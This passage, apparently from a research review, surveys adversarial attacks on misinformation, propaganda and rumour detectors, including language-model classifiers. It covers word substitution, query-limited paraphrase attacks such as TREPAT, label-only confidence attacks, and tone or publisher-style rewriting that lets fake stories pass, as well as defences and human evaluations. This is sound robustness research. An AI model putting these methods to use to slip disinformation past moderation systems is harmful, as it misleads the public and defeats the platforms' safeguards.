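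Most studies set a minimum similarity and count how many attacks succeed within it. Przybyła and colleagues argue that no single minimum suits every task, so they made similarity part of the score:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the victim classifier changes its decision and 0 otherwise. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to judge how closely two sentences agree in meaning. Character similarity is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text and then subtracted from 1.

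One text in the propaganda task begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and says that the Trump administration has been firm with Russia. The LSTM correctly labelled it propaganda with 94.8% confidence. After trying 26 versions, BERT-ATTACK replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the LSTM labelled the new text as not propaganda with 54.7% confidence. The text still contains the loaded phrase "the hysteria of the left", so the label should not have changed.

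Turning "despite" into "given" takes six edits in a text of about 130 characters, so character similarity is roughly 0.95. If semantic similarity were 0.80, the BODEGA score would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

### What the eight attacks achieved

The table shows the share of decisions each attack changed, averaged over the four victim models, with the average BODEGA score in brackets. PWWS is another word-substitution attack, SememePSO is another population search, and BAE is similar to BERT-ATTACK but can also insert words.

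| Attack | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 90% (0.56) | 72% (0.46) | 83% (0.57) | 62% (0.25) |
| Genetic | 81% (0.38) | 84% (0.49) | 77% (0.52) | 53% (0.24) |
| PWWS | 79% (0.37) | 74% (0.46) | 69% (0.48) | 46% (0.21) |
| TextFooler | 77% (0.34) | 72% (0.41) | 70% (0.46) | 46% (0.18) |
| SememePSO | 40% (0.19) | 68% (0.41) | 65% (0.44) | 26% (0.12) |
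| BAE | 60% (0.36) | 21% (0.14) | 53% (0.35) | 24% (0.10) |
| DeepWordBug | 33% (0.25) | 26% (0.20) | 31% (0.26) | 19% (0.13) |
| SCPN | 82% (0.00) | 54% (0.11) | 66% (0.07) | 41% (0.01) |

These percentages count every changed decision, including those that corrected a victim's mistake, so they aren't attack success rates. This matters most for hyperpartisan news, where the victims' F1 scores were only 0.71 to 0.78 before the attack.

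BERT-ATTACK had the best score on every task except propaganda, where Genetic did slightly better but needed 887 queries per sentence, compared with 76 for BERT-ATTACK. DeepWordBug changed the fewest classifier decisions of any attack on three of the four tasks, but the altered texts that did change a decision were the closest to the originals.

SCPN is the only attack that paraphrases the whole text. It generates about a dozen paraphrases and submits them, without using the victim's scores to guide its changes. It changed 82% of decisions on hyperpartisan news but scored 0.00, because semantic similarity was 0.09 and character similarity 0.02. Two unrelated English texts of equal length would share more characters than that, so the output was probably a small fraction of the article's length. Even on single sentences, both similarities were below 0.5. SCPN is a 2018 model, so its poor results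 on this material are weak evidence about paraphrasing with a modern language model.

Rumour detection looks like the hardest task to attack. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each of the many replies in a thread gives some indication of credibility, so an attack has to change more of them. But threads that start from a rumour were much easier to attack than threads overall. The researchers tested this by counting only the non-credible texts that the victim classifier had caught, and measuring how often an attack made them pass as credible. BERT-ATTACK got 69% of these rumours past BERT and all of them past the larger Gemma, compared with 44% and 52% when all decisions counted.

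Propaganda was also easier to attack in this direction, while fact checking was harder. A possible reason is that most training texts for propaganda and rumours were credible, so the attacked classifier may default to "credible" when an altered text contains no strong cue. The classes were about equal in the other two tasks. An attack that works well in one direction may do badly in the other, so an average over both can mislead someone who only needs to know whether false stories will get through.

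### What the successful changes looked like

Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring successes of BERT-ATTACK against the LSTM in each task and sorted them by type of change:

| Type of change | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 6 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Punctuation or typing error | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Grammar | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Small change of meaning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
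| Larger change, but only in minor sentences | 13 | – | – | 2 |
| Large change of meaning | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

They counted only the last row as failures, so 66 of 80 changes (82.5%) counted as valid. Some were as slight as replacing "homes" with "houses". In fact checking, one attack changed a film's date in the claim from 1986 to 1987, while the evidence still gave 1986. This made the claim false, so the attacked model's new answer was correct.

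In hyperpartisan news, most of the changes altered a detail but not the slant. One changed the recapture of east Aleppo to the recapture of south Aleppo. This made the article less accurate, but its partisan outlet and its argument were the same, so the label still held. A long article can contain several such errors and keep its label, which partly explains why attacks on news score so well.

These were the 20 examples with the highest BODEGA scores for each task, so the share of valid changes among all successful attacks is probably lower. For rumours, eight of the 20 had lost the original meaning, which suggests that the automatic score is unreliable for short, informal posts.

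### Are larger models harder to fool?

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer language models are often more vulnerable than older ones, with attacks on Gemma "up to 27% more successful" than those on BERT. This figure comes from attacks meant to make refuted claims pass as supported, which had a BODEGA score of 0.52 on the larger Gemma and 0.41 on BERT, the widest gap where Gemma did worse. When the attacks tried to get hyperpartisan articles past the classifier, the larger Gemma was much harder to attack than BERT, with scores of 0.31 for Gemma and 0.57 for BERT.

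The conclusion also relies on taking the most successful attack for each victim. The table shows how often three individual attacks changed any decision:

| Task | DeepWordBug: BERT | Gemma 7B | TextFooler: BERT | Gemma 7B | BERT-ATTACK: BERT | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 29% | 18% | 92% | 51% | 96% | 75% |
| Propaganda | 36% | 12% | 77% | 62% | 70% | 67% |
| Fact checking | 53% | 6% | 70% | 63% | 77% | 85% |
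| Rumours | 23% | 12% | 41% | 36% | 44% | 52% |

Gemma resisted misspellings much better than BERT on every task, especially fact checking. It also resisted TextFooler better, though the difference on rumours is small enough to be chance. BERT-ATTACK was the only attack that worked better against Gemma than against BERT, and it did so on two of the four tasks. Size therefore seems to help a good deal against unfamiliar spellings but much less against well-chosen replacement words. No model came close to withstanding every attack, so these results give little reason to expect larger models alone to solve the problem.

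### Attacks with only 50 queries

An attacker who can send hundreds of queries per text has an unrealistic advantage. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, cite estimates that social media sites allow 10 to 100 posts a day, and limit attacks to 50 queries per text.

The limit of 50 queries rules out the usual way of ranking words. BERT-ATTACK queries the victim model once for each word before it changes anything, and the hyperpartisan articles average 709 words, so it runs out of queries before replacing any words.

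Their own attack, TREPAT, gets its changes from a language model instead. It has four steps:

1. Split the text into sentences or phrases, because small language models tend to drop material when they rephrase long passages.
2. Have the language model rephrase each piece, for example in a more formal or less formal style.
3. Compare each rephrasing with the original and break it into separate changes. A sentence about rising food prices might yield "surge in" for "rise of" and "has caused" for "is resulting in".
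4. Apply these changes one after another, keeping a few of the versions that lower the victim's confidence most, until the label flips.

TREPAT includes the third step because a full rephrasing usually changes far more than necessary. A simpler version skips this step and submits the rephrasings as they are. The table shows the share of BERT's decisions that changed, alongside the earlier result for unlimited queries.

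| Task | BERT-ATTACK, no limit | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | Simple TREPAT, 50 queries | Full TREPAT, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 96% | 0% | 30% | 19% |
| Propaganda | 70% | 35% | 56% | 39% |
| Fact checking | 77% | 31% | 64% | 44% |
| Rumours | 44% | 5% | 17% | 14% |

The query limit reduced attack success against BERT by more than the gap between any two models in the original BODEGA tests. With the limit, BERT-ATTACK's success on news articles fell from nearly total to zero. When the researchers removed its ranking step and let it pick words at random, it changed 11% of decisions, still far fewer than TREPAT changed.

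Across the four victims and four tasks, one of the two versions of TREPAT had the best BODEGA score in 14 of 16 cases and tied for best in another. This advantage held only under tight query limits, and at 250 queries a method that searches more widely did better. The simple version changed more decisions, but on single propaganda sentences it preserved only about half the meaning, as measured by BLEURT, so the full version scored higher there.

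Two linguists usually judged that TREPAT preserved meaning better than the best rival attack. However, one of its altered claims repeated a word, describing a film as "an american 1986 american movie". TREPAT's language model also avoided crude or sensitive wording, so some of its suggestions were unusable in crude texts.

Larger models were again not consistently more robust to attack. The simple version of TREPAT changed fewer of the larger Gemma model's decisions than BERT's on news articles (23% vs. 30%), but more on propaganda (75% vs. 56%).

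### Attacking a language model through its stated confidence

TREPAT still needs the victim classifier's confidence score, which the operators of a moderation system would be unlikely to reveal. A commercial language model used as a classifier often returns only the text of its answer, so an attacker has label-only access.

Formento and colleagues got around this with an attack that prompts the model for several guesses at the label and a confidence level for each, from "lowest" to "highest". Each guess adds points to its label, with more points for higher confidence, and a label's estimated probability is its share of all the points. If "positive" has 60 points and "negative" has 20, the estimate for "positive" is 0.75. The attack then picks words at random, tries synonyms for them and keeps any that lower the estimate for the current label.

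This works only if the stated confidence is informative. On SST, confidence estimates from Llama 3 8B separated positive from negative sentences very well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.97.

| Victim | Accuracy before the attack | After the best label-only attack | After the confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 90.6% | 81.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 87.9% | 74.3% | 71.8% |

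The stated confidence helped the attack a lot against Llama but only a little against Mistral. With it, the attack overturned about 20% of Llama's correct answers, whereas TextFooler had overturned 87% of BERT's on MR.

Much of Llama's apparent fourfold advantage in robustness could come from the weaker attack. The confidence attack changes at most five words and doesn't look for the most important ones first. When TextFooler also picked its words at random, BERT kept an accuracy of 68.3% on MR, not far below Llama's 72.7% on sentences from the same film reviews. Formento and colleagues found that the confidence attack succeeded more often when they let it change more words or try more synonyms.

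Some successful attacks are doubtful as well. One review called a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". The attack changed "refreshingly" to "blithely" and "look" to "heed", and the estimated probability that the review was negative rose from 0.13 to 0.78. But "refreshingly" was most of the praise, and "a blithely serious heed at young women" barely makes sense, so a person might hesitate over the label too.

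*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) tested fake news detection, which Formento and colleagues did not. It used statements from LIAR and used GPT-4o to write attacks on the much larger Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. LIAR is an awkward test for this purpose because classifiers do so poorly on the unaltered statements that a changed answer often replaces one poorly founded guess with another.

All these victim models date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small. Clumsy synonyms may cause fewer errors in stronger models, but replacing words is a narrow attack because it leaves an article's tone largely intact. According to *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026), recent detectors tend to classify neutral-toned news as real and more emotional news as fake, which gives an attacker a reason to change the tone of the whole article instead.

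## Experiments that rewrite whole articles, and training against them

A modern language model can change the tone of a whole article in one request, and it preserves the content much better than SCPN, the older paraphraser used in the BODEGA tests.

### Swapping the styles of real and fake news

Wu and colleagues trained detectors on ordinary articles and tested them on articles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten, the fake ones in the style of CNN and the real ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. The table shows macro-F1 before and after the rewriting.

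| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B, zero-shot | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

LLaMA2-13B lost 38 points on LUN, an often-quoted figure and the largest loss among 13 detectors. RoBERTa lost 11.2 points on PolitiFact, 3.1 on GossipCop and 29.7 on LUN.

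The rewriting changed both real and fake articles, so these losses combine fake articles that the detector now accepts with real ones that it now rejects. Someone spreading a false story needs only the first kind of error. On PolitiFact, RoBERTa made roughly ten more mistakes on the 90 test articles after restyling. Depending on how those mistakes split between real and fake articles, restyling got between zero and about ten more of the 45 fakes past the detector.

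Wu and colleagues don't report the two kinds of error separately, but comparing their four test sets helps separate them. They rewrote fake articles in the style of CNN or the New York Times and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer or The Sun, a British tabloid, with one set for each combination. On LUN, RoBERTa scored 52.5 with CNN and the Enquirer but 68.3 with CNN and The Sun. The fake articles are in CNN's style in both sets, so the 16-point difference comes from the real ones. Replacing CNN with the New York Times changed the score by only about one point. Much of RoBERTa's drop on LUN therefore came from rejecting real news because it read like the National Enquirer.

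Another test rewrites every article in one style, so that style neither helps the detector tell fake from real nor misleads it. Park, Han and colleagues (2024) did this with the same four publishers' styles in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*. On PolitiFact, an ordinary detector's AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.813 when every article was in CNN's style, and to between 0.859 and 0.879 with the other three. The detector still usually scored a fake article as more likely to be fake than a real one. But AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off for calling an article fake, so these scores can't show how many fakes would pass if CNN's style made every article look more credible.

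### Changing only the emotional tone

Detectors trained on celebrity news can be sensitive to tone, even though RoBERTa's loss on GossipCop was small when publishers' styles were swapped. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth told a language model to make real articles more negative and fake ones more positive without changing any facts. RoBERTa's F1 on GossipCop fell from 74.1 to 58.0, about five times the loss from the style swap. On PolitiFact it fell from 81.3 to 59.8.

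The researchers had expected detectors to link a positive tone with real news and a negative one with fake news. To check, they gave zero-shot Llama 3.1 8B a positive, a negative and a neutral version of every article, and counted how many predictions changed in each class. Adding up their counts for GossipCop, which has 792 real and 792 fake test articles, gives these totals:

| Version | Real articles wrongly flagged | Fake articles caught |
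|---|---|---|
| Original | 159 (20%) | 267 (34%) |
| Neutral | 162 (20%) | 201 (25%) |
| Positive | 401 (51%) | 438 (55%) |
| Negative | 431 (54%) | 505 (64%) |

Emotional wording of either kind made the model much more likely to label an article fake, whether or not it was. Neutral wording made the model miss more fake articles but barely changed how it classified real ones. On PolitiFact, the number of fake articles it caught fell from 22 of 45 to 16 with neutral wording and rose to 25 or 30 with emotional wording, depending on the kind. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that legitimate news agencies usually write neutrally, while fake news relies on emotion to persuade.

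These counts show that a combined score can mislead. When the researchers made real articles negative and fake ones positive, this model's F1 on GossipCop fell from 54.4 to 50.4. The whole loss came from real articles, and the model caught more of the fakes than before. A propagandist who made every story more positive would have had more of them caught. Rewriting them in a neutral tone would have helped the propagandist only a little, because the model already missed two thirds of the fakes.

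### Confidence after rewriting

A detector that has low confidence in its labels for restyled articles could pass them to a person. Singh and colleagues tested whether confidence falls along with accuracy in three zero-shot models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on the articles that Wu and colleagues had restyled.

A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. Singh and colleagues sorted each model's n predictions into ten equal ranges of confidence. For each group B_m, they took the difference between acc(B_m), the share of correct predictions, and conf(B_m), the average confidence. ECE is the average difference, weighted by the size of the group:

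ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

Suppose a model gives 80 answers with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 60 right, and gives another 20 with an average confidence of 0.65 and gets 13 right. The differences between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, so ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16.

The researchers also tracked how each answer formed across the model's layers, using the logit lens. This technique applies the model's final output step to each layer's values to get a provisional answer and a confidence. With original articles, Llama's answer emerged around layer 22 of 32. Its confidence then exceeded its accuracy until the last layers brought the confidence back down. On LUN, Llama finished with an accuracy of 0.869 and an ECE of only 0.016.

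On the restyled LUN articles, the last layers no longer corrected the overconfidence. Llama's accuracy fell to 0.371 on the most damaging of the four test sets, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its accuracy averaged 0.49 across all four sets, and its ECE averaged about 0.34. For every combination of model and dataset, accuracy on the most damaging set was below chance.

Singh and colleagues describe the models as just as confident as before, at near 0.95 in the upper layers, but their figures for the final layer imply slightly lower confidence. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so Llama's was at most about 0.82 on restyled LUN articles, compared with about 0.87 on the originals. Even 82% confidence gives an operator no useful warning when the model is right half the time.

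The study doesn't report errors on real and fake articles separately, but its accuracy scores partly show whether the models swapped the labels or just erred heavily on one class. On LUN, Llama's accuracy was about 0.37 in the two sets that used the National Enquirer and about 0.59 in the two that used The Sun. Only the real articles differ between matching sets, and they make up half of each, so the share of real articles that Llama judged correctly must have differed by about 44 percentage points. Even if Llama got every real article wrong in the worst set, it must also have missed at least a quarter of the fakes.

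The researchers compared articles with versions in four tones to see which tones made the models perform worse. Objective and neutral versions changed ECE by between −0.03 and +0.10. Sensational and emotional versions raised it by 0.22 to 0.40, and accuracy fell to between 58% and 83% of its original value. GPT-3.5 wrote all the versions, and its sensational writing may be unusually uniform. The study also had no control task, such as naming each article's topic. If the models had become equally bad at that, the cause would be unfamiliar text in general rather than something specific to judging truth. Singh and colleagues call testing a control task the most important experiment still to be done.

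### Which direction of rewriting matters

Singh and colleagues found neutral rewrites nearly harmless, while Tahmasebi and colleagues concluded that a neutral tone makes fake news hardest to detect. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. A model that labels more articles "real" misses more fakes but may also flag fewer real articles, so its accuracy can stay about the same. Macro-F1 falls when a model assigns one label too often. Llama 3.1's macro-F1 was clearly lower on the neutral versions of GossipCop than on the positive ones (48.7 against 52.3), but its accuracy was 52% on both.

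For someone trying to get a false story past a zero-shot model, rewriting in a neutral style is the relevant case, and the number of fakes caught matters more than accuracy or calibration. Sensational rewriting seems mainly to make real news look fake. Honest reports written in an excitable style could be mislabeled the same way even if nobody is attacking the detector.

Tone may affect stronger models less. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 real celebrity stories from GossipCop as hard news, the sober style of political and crime reporting. If tone had caused the false alarms, fewer of the rewrites should have been labeled fake.

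DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged five stories before the rewriting and five after, but only two stories were flagged both times. GPT-5.2 flagged 11 before and 16 after, a difference that could be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few errors on either version. Some of the changes were probably noise. When Lai repeated an identical prompt on 249 real stories that DeepSeek had flagged, DeepSeek changed its answer on 94.

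Subject matter seemed to affect the models' verdicts more than style did. In the full sample, DeepSeek flagged 17.5% of real celebrity stories and 7.4% of real hard news as fake, and GPT-5.2 flagged 20.9% and 12.1%. The other two models showed no such gap. Lai read the reasons given for 85 of the false alarms, and most were based on the idea that claims about private life are impossible to verify or that entertainment journalism is less trustworthy in general. The rewriting test covered only real stories, so it doesn't show whether a sober tone helps false ones get past these models.

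### Training on restyled articles

Wu and colleagues responded to their own attack with SheepDog, a RoBERTa detector trained to give the same answer whatever an article's style. The training works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article in two sober tones (objective and neutral) and two lurid ones (emotional and sensational). Training uses one sober and one lurid version, picked at random, alongside the original.
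2. The detector predicts a label for each version. Call the predictions ỹ for the original, ỹ_R for the sober version and ỹ_F for the lurid one.
3. GPT-3.5 also picks out which of four faults each fake article has: a lack of credible sources, conflict with reputable sources, false or misleading information, or biased opinion. Real articles automatically count as having none. The detector learns to predict these faults as well as the label.

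Training minimises the sum of three losses, L = L_news + L_style + L_attr. L_news is the usual error on the original article, and L_attr is the error in predicting the faults, averaged over the three versions. The style loss penalises disagreement between versions:

L_style = ½ · [KL(ỹ_R, ỹ) + KL(ỹ_F, ỹ)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical and rises steeply as they move apart. If the detector gives the original a 0.9 probability of being fake and the sober version 0.3, the penalty is more than 20 times what it would be if the sober version got 0.8. A detector could reduce L_style to zero by giving every article a probability of 0.5, so it also needs L_news to learn the right labels.

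The table shows F1 on articles restyled as CNN and the National Enquirer, with each part of the method removed in turn.

| Training | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, original articles only | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| With faults but no rewrites | 76.7 | 71.0 | 53.3 |
| With rewrites but no faults | 80.7 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| Full SheepDog | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the rewrites. The faults added less than a point on each dataset, perhaps because they give mostly the same information as the label, since only fake articles can have faults.

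SheepDog did slightly better than RoBERTa on the unaltered PolitiFact and GossipCop articles and much better on LUN, where F1 rose from 82.1 to 93.0. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain on LUN to its test articles coming from publishers absent from the training data, which favors a detector that ignores house style. This explanation is doubtful because they elsewhere describe their split of LUN as random, which would normally put the same publishers in both the training and test sets.

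The protection depends partly on how closely the training rewrites resemble the attack. F1 on restyled LUN articles was about 77 when the lurid versions in training were only emotional, and about 86 when they were only sensational, which is closer to the National Enquirer's style. GPT-3.5 wrote both the training versions and the attacks, so SheepDog might have learned patterns specific to that model's writing. Park and colleagues tested this on PolitiFact by having Gemini-Pro write the attacks instead. SheepDog's average AUC was 0.890, compared with 0.901 against GPT-3.5, so the overlap explains little of its success there.

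AdStyle, the method that Park and colleagues propose, searches for styles that confuse the detector instead of using four chosen in advance. In each of ten rounds, GPT-3.5 receives earlier rewriting instructions, along with how well they confused the detector, and generates 30 new ones. The researchers test each on 30 training articles and keep three, favouring instructions that bring AUC close to 0.5, preserve the meaning and differ from one another. The instructions soon shifted from journalistic styles towards surreal and apocalyptic tones.

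Averaged over the four publisher styles, AUC on PolitiFact was 0.940 for AdStyle, 0.901 for SheepDog and 0.855 for the ordinary detector. The gaps were smaller on GossipCop, where the AUCs were 0.872, 0.867 and 0.845 in the same order. Most of AdStyle's benefit came from showing GPT-3.5 the earlier results. Without them, its AUC on PolitiFact fell to 0.883, whereas picking three of the proposed instructions at random lowered it only to 0.930.

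### Neutralising articles before classifying them

Tahmasebi and colleagues try to remove tone instead of making the detector ignore it. In their system, AdSent, a language model rewrites every article neutrally, in training and in use, and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B classifies only the neutral version. The rewriting should therefore remove any emotional wording an attacker has added. A check on PolitiFact supports this: when the researchers made articles positive or negative and then neutralised them, zero-shot Llama's F1 was within two points of its score on articles neutralised directly.

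On the neutralised test sets, AdSent had an F1 of 87.8 for PolitiFact and 78.3 for GossipCop, while SheepDog scored 83.0 and 39.6. SheepDog flagged 93% of the neutralised real GossipCop articles as fake, whereas the zero-shot models tended to classify neutral text as real. SheepDog's result is odd because its training included neutral rewrites.

One possible reason is that a detector trained on E! Online's stories may associate real news with the style of celebrity journalism, which the neutral versions lack. DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the original articles, made this error less often, flagging 45% of the neutralised real stories as fake. It also detected 87% of the neutralised fakes, so neutral wording doesn't get false stories past every detector.

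AdSent also did better than SheepDog on the four publisher-style sets for PolitiFact, with F1 scores of 84.4 to 87.7 compared with 79.9 to 82.4. The difference is four or five articles out of 90. Llama 3.1 8B is far larger than RoBERTa, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from neutralising the articles.

### Training on the most harmful rewrite

*MANTIS* (2026) presents a method of the same name that trains on whichever rewrite is hardest for the detector at the time. GPT-5-mini first makes six versions of each article, without being told whether it is real or fake:

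- one in mainstream newspaper style and one in tabloid style;
- one with neutral emotion and one with heightened emotion;
- one framed as useful public information and one framed to attract reactions and shares.

A preliminary test suggested that the kind of rewrite that causes a misclassification varies from article to article. Of the GossipCop articles that zero-shot Llama 3.1 8B originally classified correctly, it misclassified 41 only after the change of style, 42 only after the change of emotion, and 82 only after the change of framing. Training every article against the same kind of rewrite would miss many of these errors.

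Let x be an article with label y, V the set of its six rewrites, and ℓ(x, y) = −log p(y | x) the loss, which is low when the detector gives the correct label a high probability p. Training minimises the average over all articles of

λ · ℓ(x, y) + (1 − λ) · max ℓ(v, y) over all v in V.

The weight λ was 0.714 for GossipCop. Suppose the detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.4 on the tabloid version and at least 0.6 on the other five rewrites. The losses for the first two are 0.105 and 0.916, so the article adds 0.714 × 0.105 + 0.286 × 0.916 = 0.34 to the total loss. The other five rewrites don't count at this step. If the detector improves enough on the tabloid version, another rewrite will have the highest loss and take its place.

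In the test, each article had one rewrite of each type. Fake articles got the sober version and real ones the lurid or attention-seeking version, so the scores again mix missed fakes with rejected real news. The main measure is an attack success rate that counts a correct prediction as overturned if any of the three rewrites changed it:

| Detector | GossipCop | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| SheepDog | 8.61% | 16.46% |
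| AdSent | 12.87% | 8.64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on originals only | 9.13% | 11.84% |
| The same with a random rewrite | 8.95% | 9.83% |
| The same with the worst rewrite (MANTIS) | 5.06% | 7.51% |

On GossipCop, MANTIS lowered the best earlier result from 8.61% to 5.06%, or from about 104 overturned predictions to 63. On PolitiFact, the drop from 8.64% to 7.51% amounts to about one article in a test set of 90. The improvement on GossipCop depended on choosing the worst rewrite, since adding random ones made almost no difference.

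On GossipCop, Llama trained only on the original articles was harder to mislead than AdSent, which uses the same model. The training settings differed, but AdSent's lead over SheepDog in the earlier tests is probably due in part to its larger model.

MANTIS held up less well against the publisher-style attacks than against its own kinds of rewrite. On PolitiFact, its F1 fell from 93.5 on the original articles to 82.0 on those rewritten in the styles of CNN and the National Enquirer. AdSent scored 85.5 on the same rewrites. When The Sun replaced the National Enquirer as the tabloid, MANTIS scored about one point higher than AdSent.

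*MANTIS* also reports results for prompted models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash classified 81% of the original PolitiFact articles correctly, but only 62% to 66% of the rewrites, depending on the set. For 25% of the articles it had classified correctly, at least one rewrite made it answer wrongly. That share was 46% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 21% with 70 billion. But for Qwen2.5 it was 22% with 7 billion and 28% with 72 billion, so larger models again weren't consistently more robust.

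DeepSeek's 10% share on GossipCop is weak evidence that it is much more stable there, because it got only 60% of the original articles right on a test set where guessing would give 50%. A model that mostly gives the same answer has few correct answers for a rewrite to overturn.

The researchers also tested detectors trained on English celebrity gossip from GossipCop on 1,350 Chinese posts from Weibo. MANTIS classified 61% of the original posts correctly, compared with 67% for the same Llama model with no training on the task. On the three sets of rewritten posts, MANTIS scored 58% to 61% and the untrained Llama scored 36% to 49%. The training had made the model more stable under rewriting but somewhat less accurate on the original posts.

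### Whether the rewrites keep the claims

All these tests give a rewritten article its original label, which is fair only if the rewriting leaves the claims intact. Wu and colleagues checked this on GossipCop and LUN by having GPT-3.5 extract the main claim from an article and judge whether the objective version supported it, then repeat the check with the two versions swapped. GPT-3.5 judged the claims supported in 86% to 89% of pairs.

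GPT-3.5 judged its own rewrites, and only the objective versions. One of those versions softened a fake story's account of photographs of someone smoking marijuana by adding "allegedly". The check didn't cover tabloid versions of real articles, where exaggeration seems more likely. If one of these contains an invented detail, a detector that flags it may be right even though the test counts this as an error.

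Tahmasebi and colleagues had an expert compare 30 rewrites with their originals, ten in each tone. All ten neutral versions kept the facts, but three of the ten negative ones did not, mostly because the rewriting had altered quotations. Their first attack used negative rewrites as the real news, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been reasonable responses to articles that were no longer accurate.

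The rewriting instructions in *MANTIS* are stricter and require quotations to stay word for word. Two people compared 60 rewrites, half of them Chinese, with the originals and agreed after discussion that 58 had kept the claims. At that rate, about 10% of articles would have an altered claim in at least one of three rewrites. Rewriting overturned a quarter of DeepSeek's correct answers on PolitiFact, which is too many for altered claims to explain. For MANTIS on GossipCop, it overturned only 5% of correct answers, which is less than 10%, so altered claims could account for some of the errors that remain after training.

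## Studies with human readers and writers

An adversarial example is valid only if the altered text keeps the same correct label, but attack programs check this with automatic similarity scores. Some researchers have tested those scores by asking people to read the altered texts. Others have asked people to write the texts, either to mislead a classifier or to test whether its prediction changes when the correct label does.

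### Whether altered texts keep their meaning

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, divide the conditions that an attack may have to meet into four kinds. They illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

- Semantics: the meaning must stay the same, so "summer's" can't become "winter's".
- Grammaticality: the change must not add errors, such as "Shall I compares thee".
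- Overlap: most of the characters must stay the same, which rules out heavy misspelling.
- Non-suspicion: the text must not look altered. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but nobody would take it for Shakespeare.

TextFooler, which replaces influential words with near-synonyms, is supposed to meet all four. Morris and colleagues took 100 successful attacks for each dataset and had ten crowd workers rate how far they agreed that each one preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the Genetic attack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). In one case, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

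Earlier studies reported better ratings partly because they asked people how "similar" two texts were. People tend to give a high similarity rating to texts that share most of their words, even when the meaning has changed.

Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings to set TextFooler's thresholds. TextFooler accepts a replacement if the cosine similarity between the two words' vectors is at least 0.5. People generally agreed that a replacement preserved the meaning only when that similarity reached about 0.9 and the similarity between the vectors for the whole texts reached 0.98. The researchers also added a grammar checker.

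| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original thresholds | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, stricter thresholds | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Attack success rate, original thresholds | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success rate, stricter thresholds | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

The word threshold restricted the attack most. Without it, the attack succeeded on 52.9% of MR extracts, compared with 28.7% without the whole-text threshold and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

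Loose thresholds had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had looked more effective than Genetic, but when both used TextFooler's thresholds on MR, Genetic's search method succeeded slightly more often (95.0% vs. 91.1%), though it needed about 40 times as many queries.

BERT may be vulnerable to more meaning-preserving changes than the low success rates suggest, because a cut-off of 0.9 also rejects some good synonyms and a better search might find more that pass. Preserving meaning is also a stricter standard than sentiment classification requires. Changing "the acting is wonderful" to "the directing is wonderful" alters the meaning, but the review is still positive.

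### Whether readers still give the same label

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran nine word-substitution attacks on classifiers trained on IMDB, MR and Yelp, and kept successful examples of up to 50 words. They then asked 378 participants to label five altered and five original texts each, mixed together. No participant saw both versions of the same text.

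Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the attacks changed the class readers perceived in 28.14% of the altered texts. But readers also disagreed with the label on 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

The average hides large differences between attacks:

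| Attack | Altered texts labelled correctly | Altered texts judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
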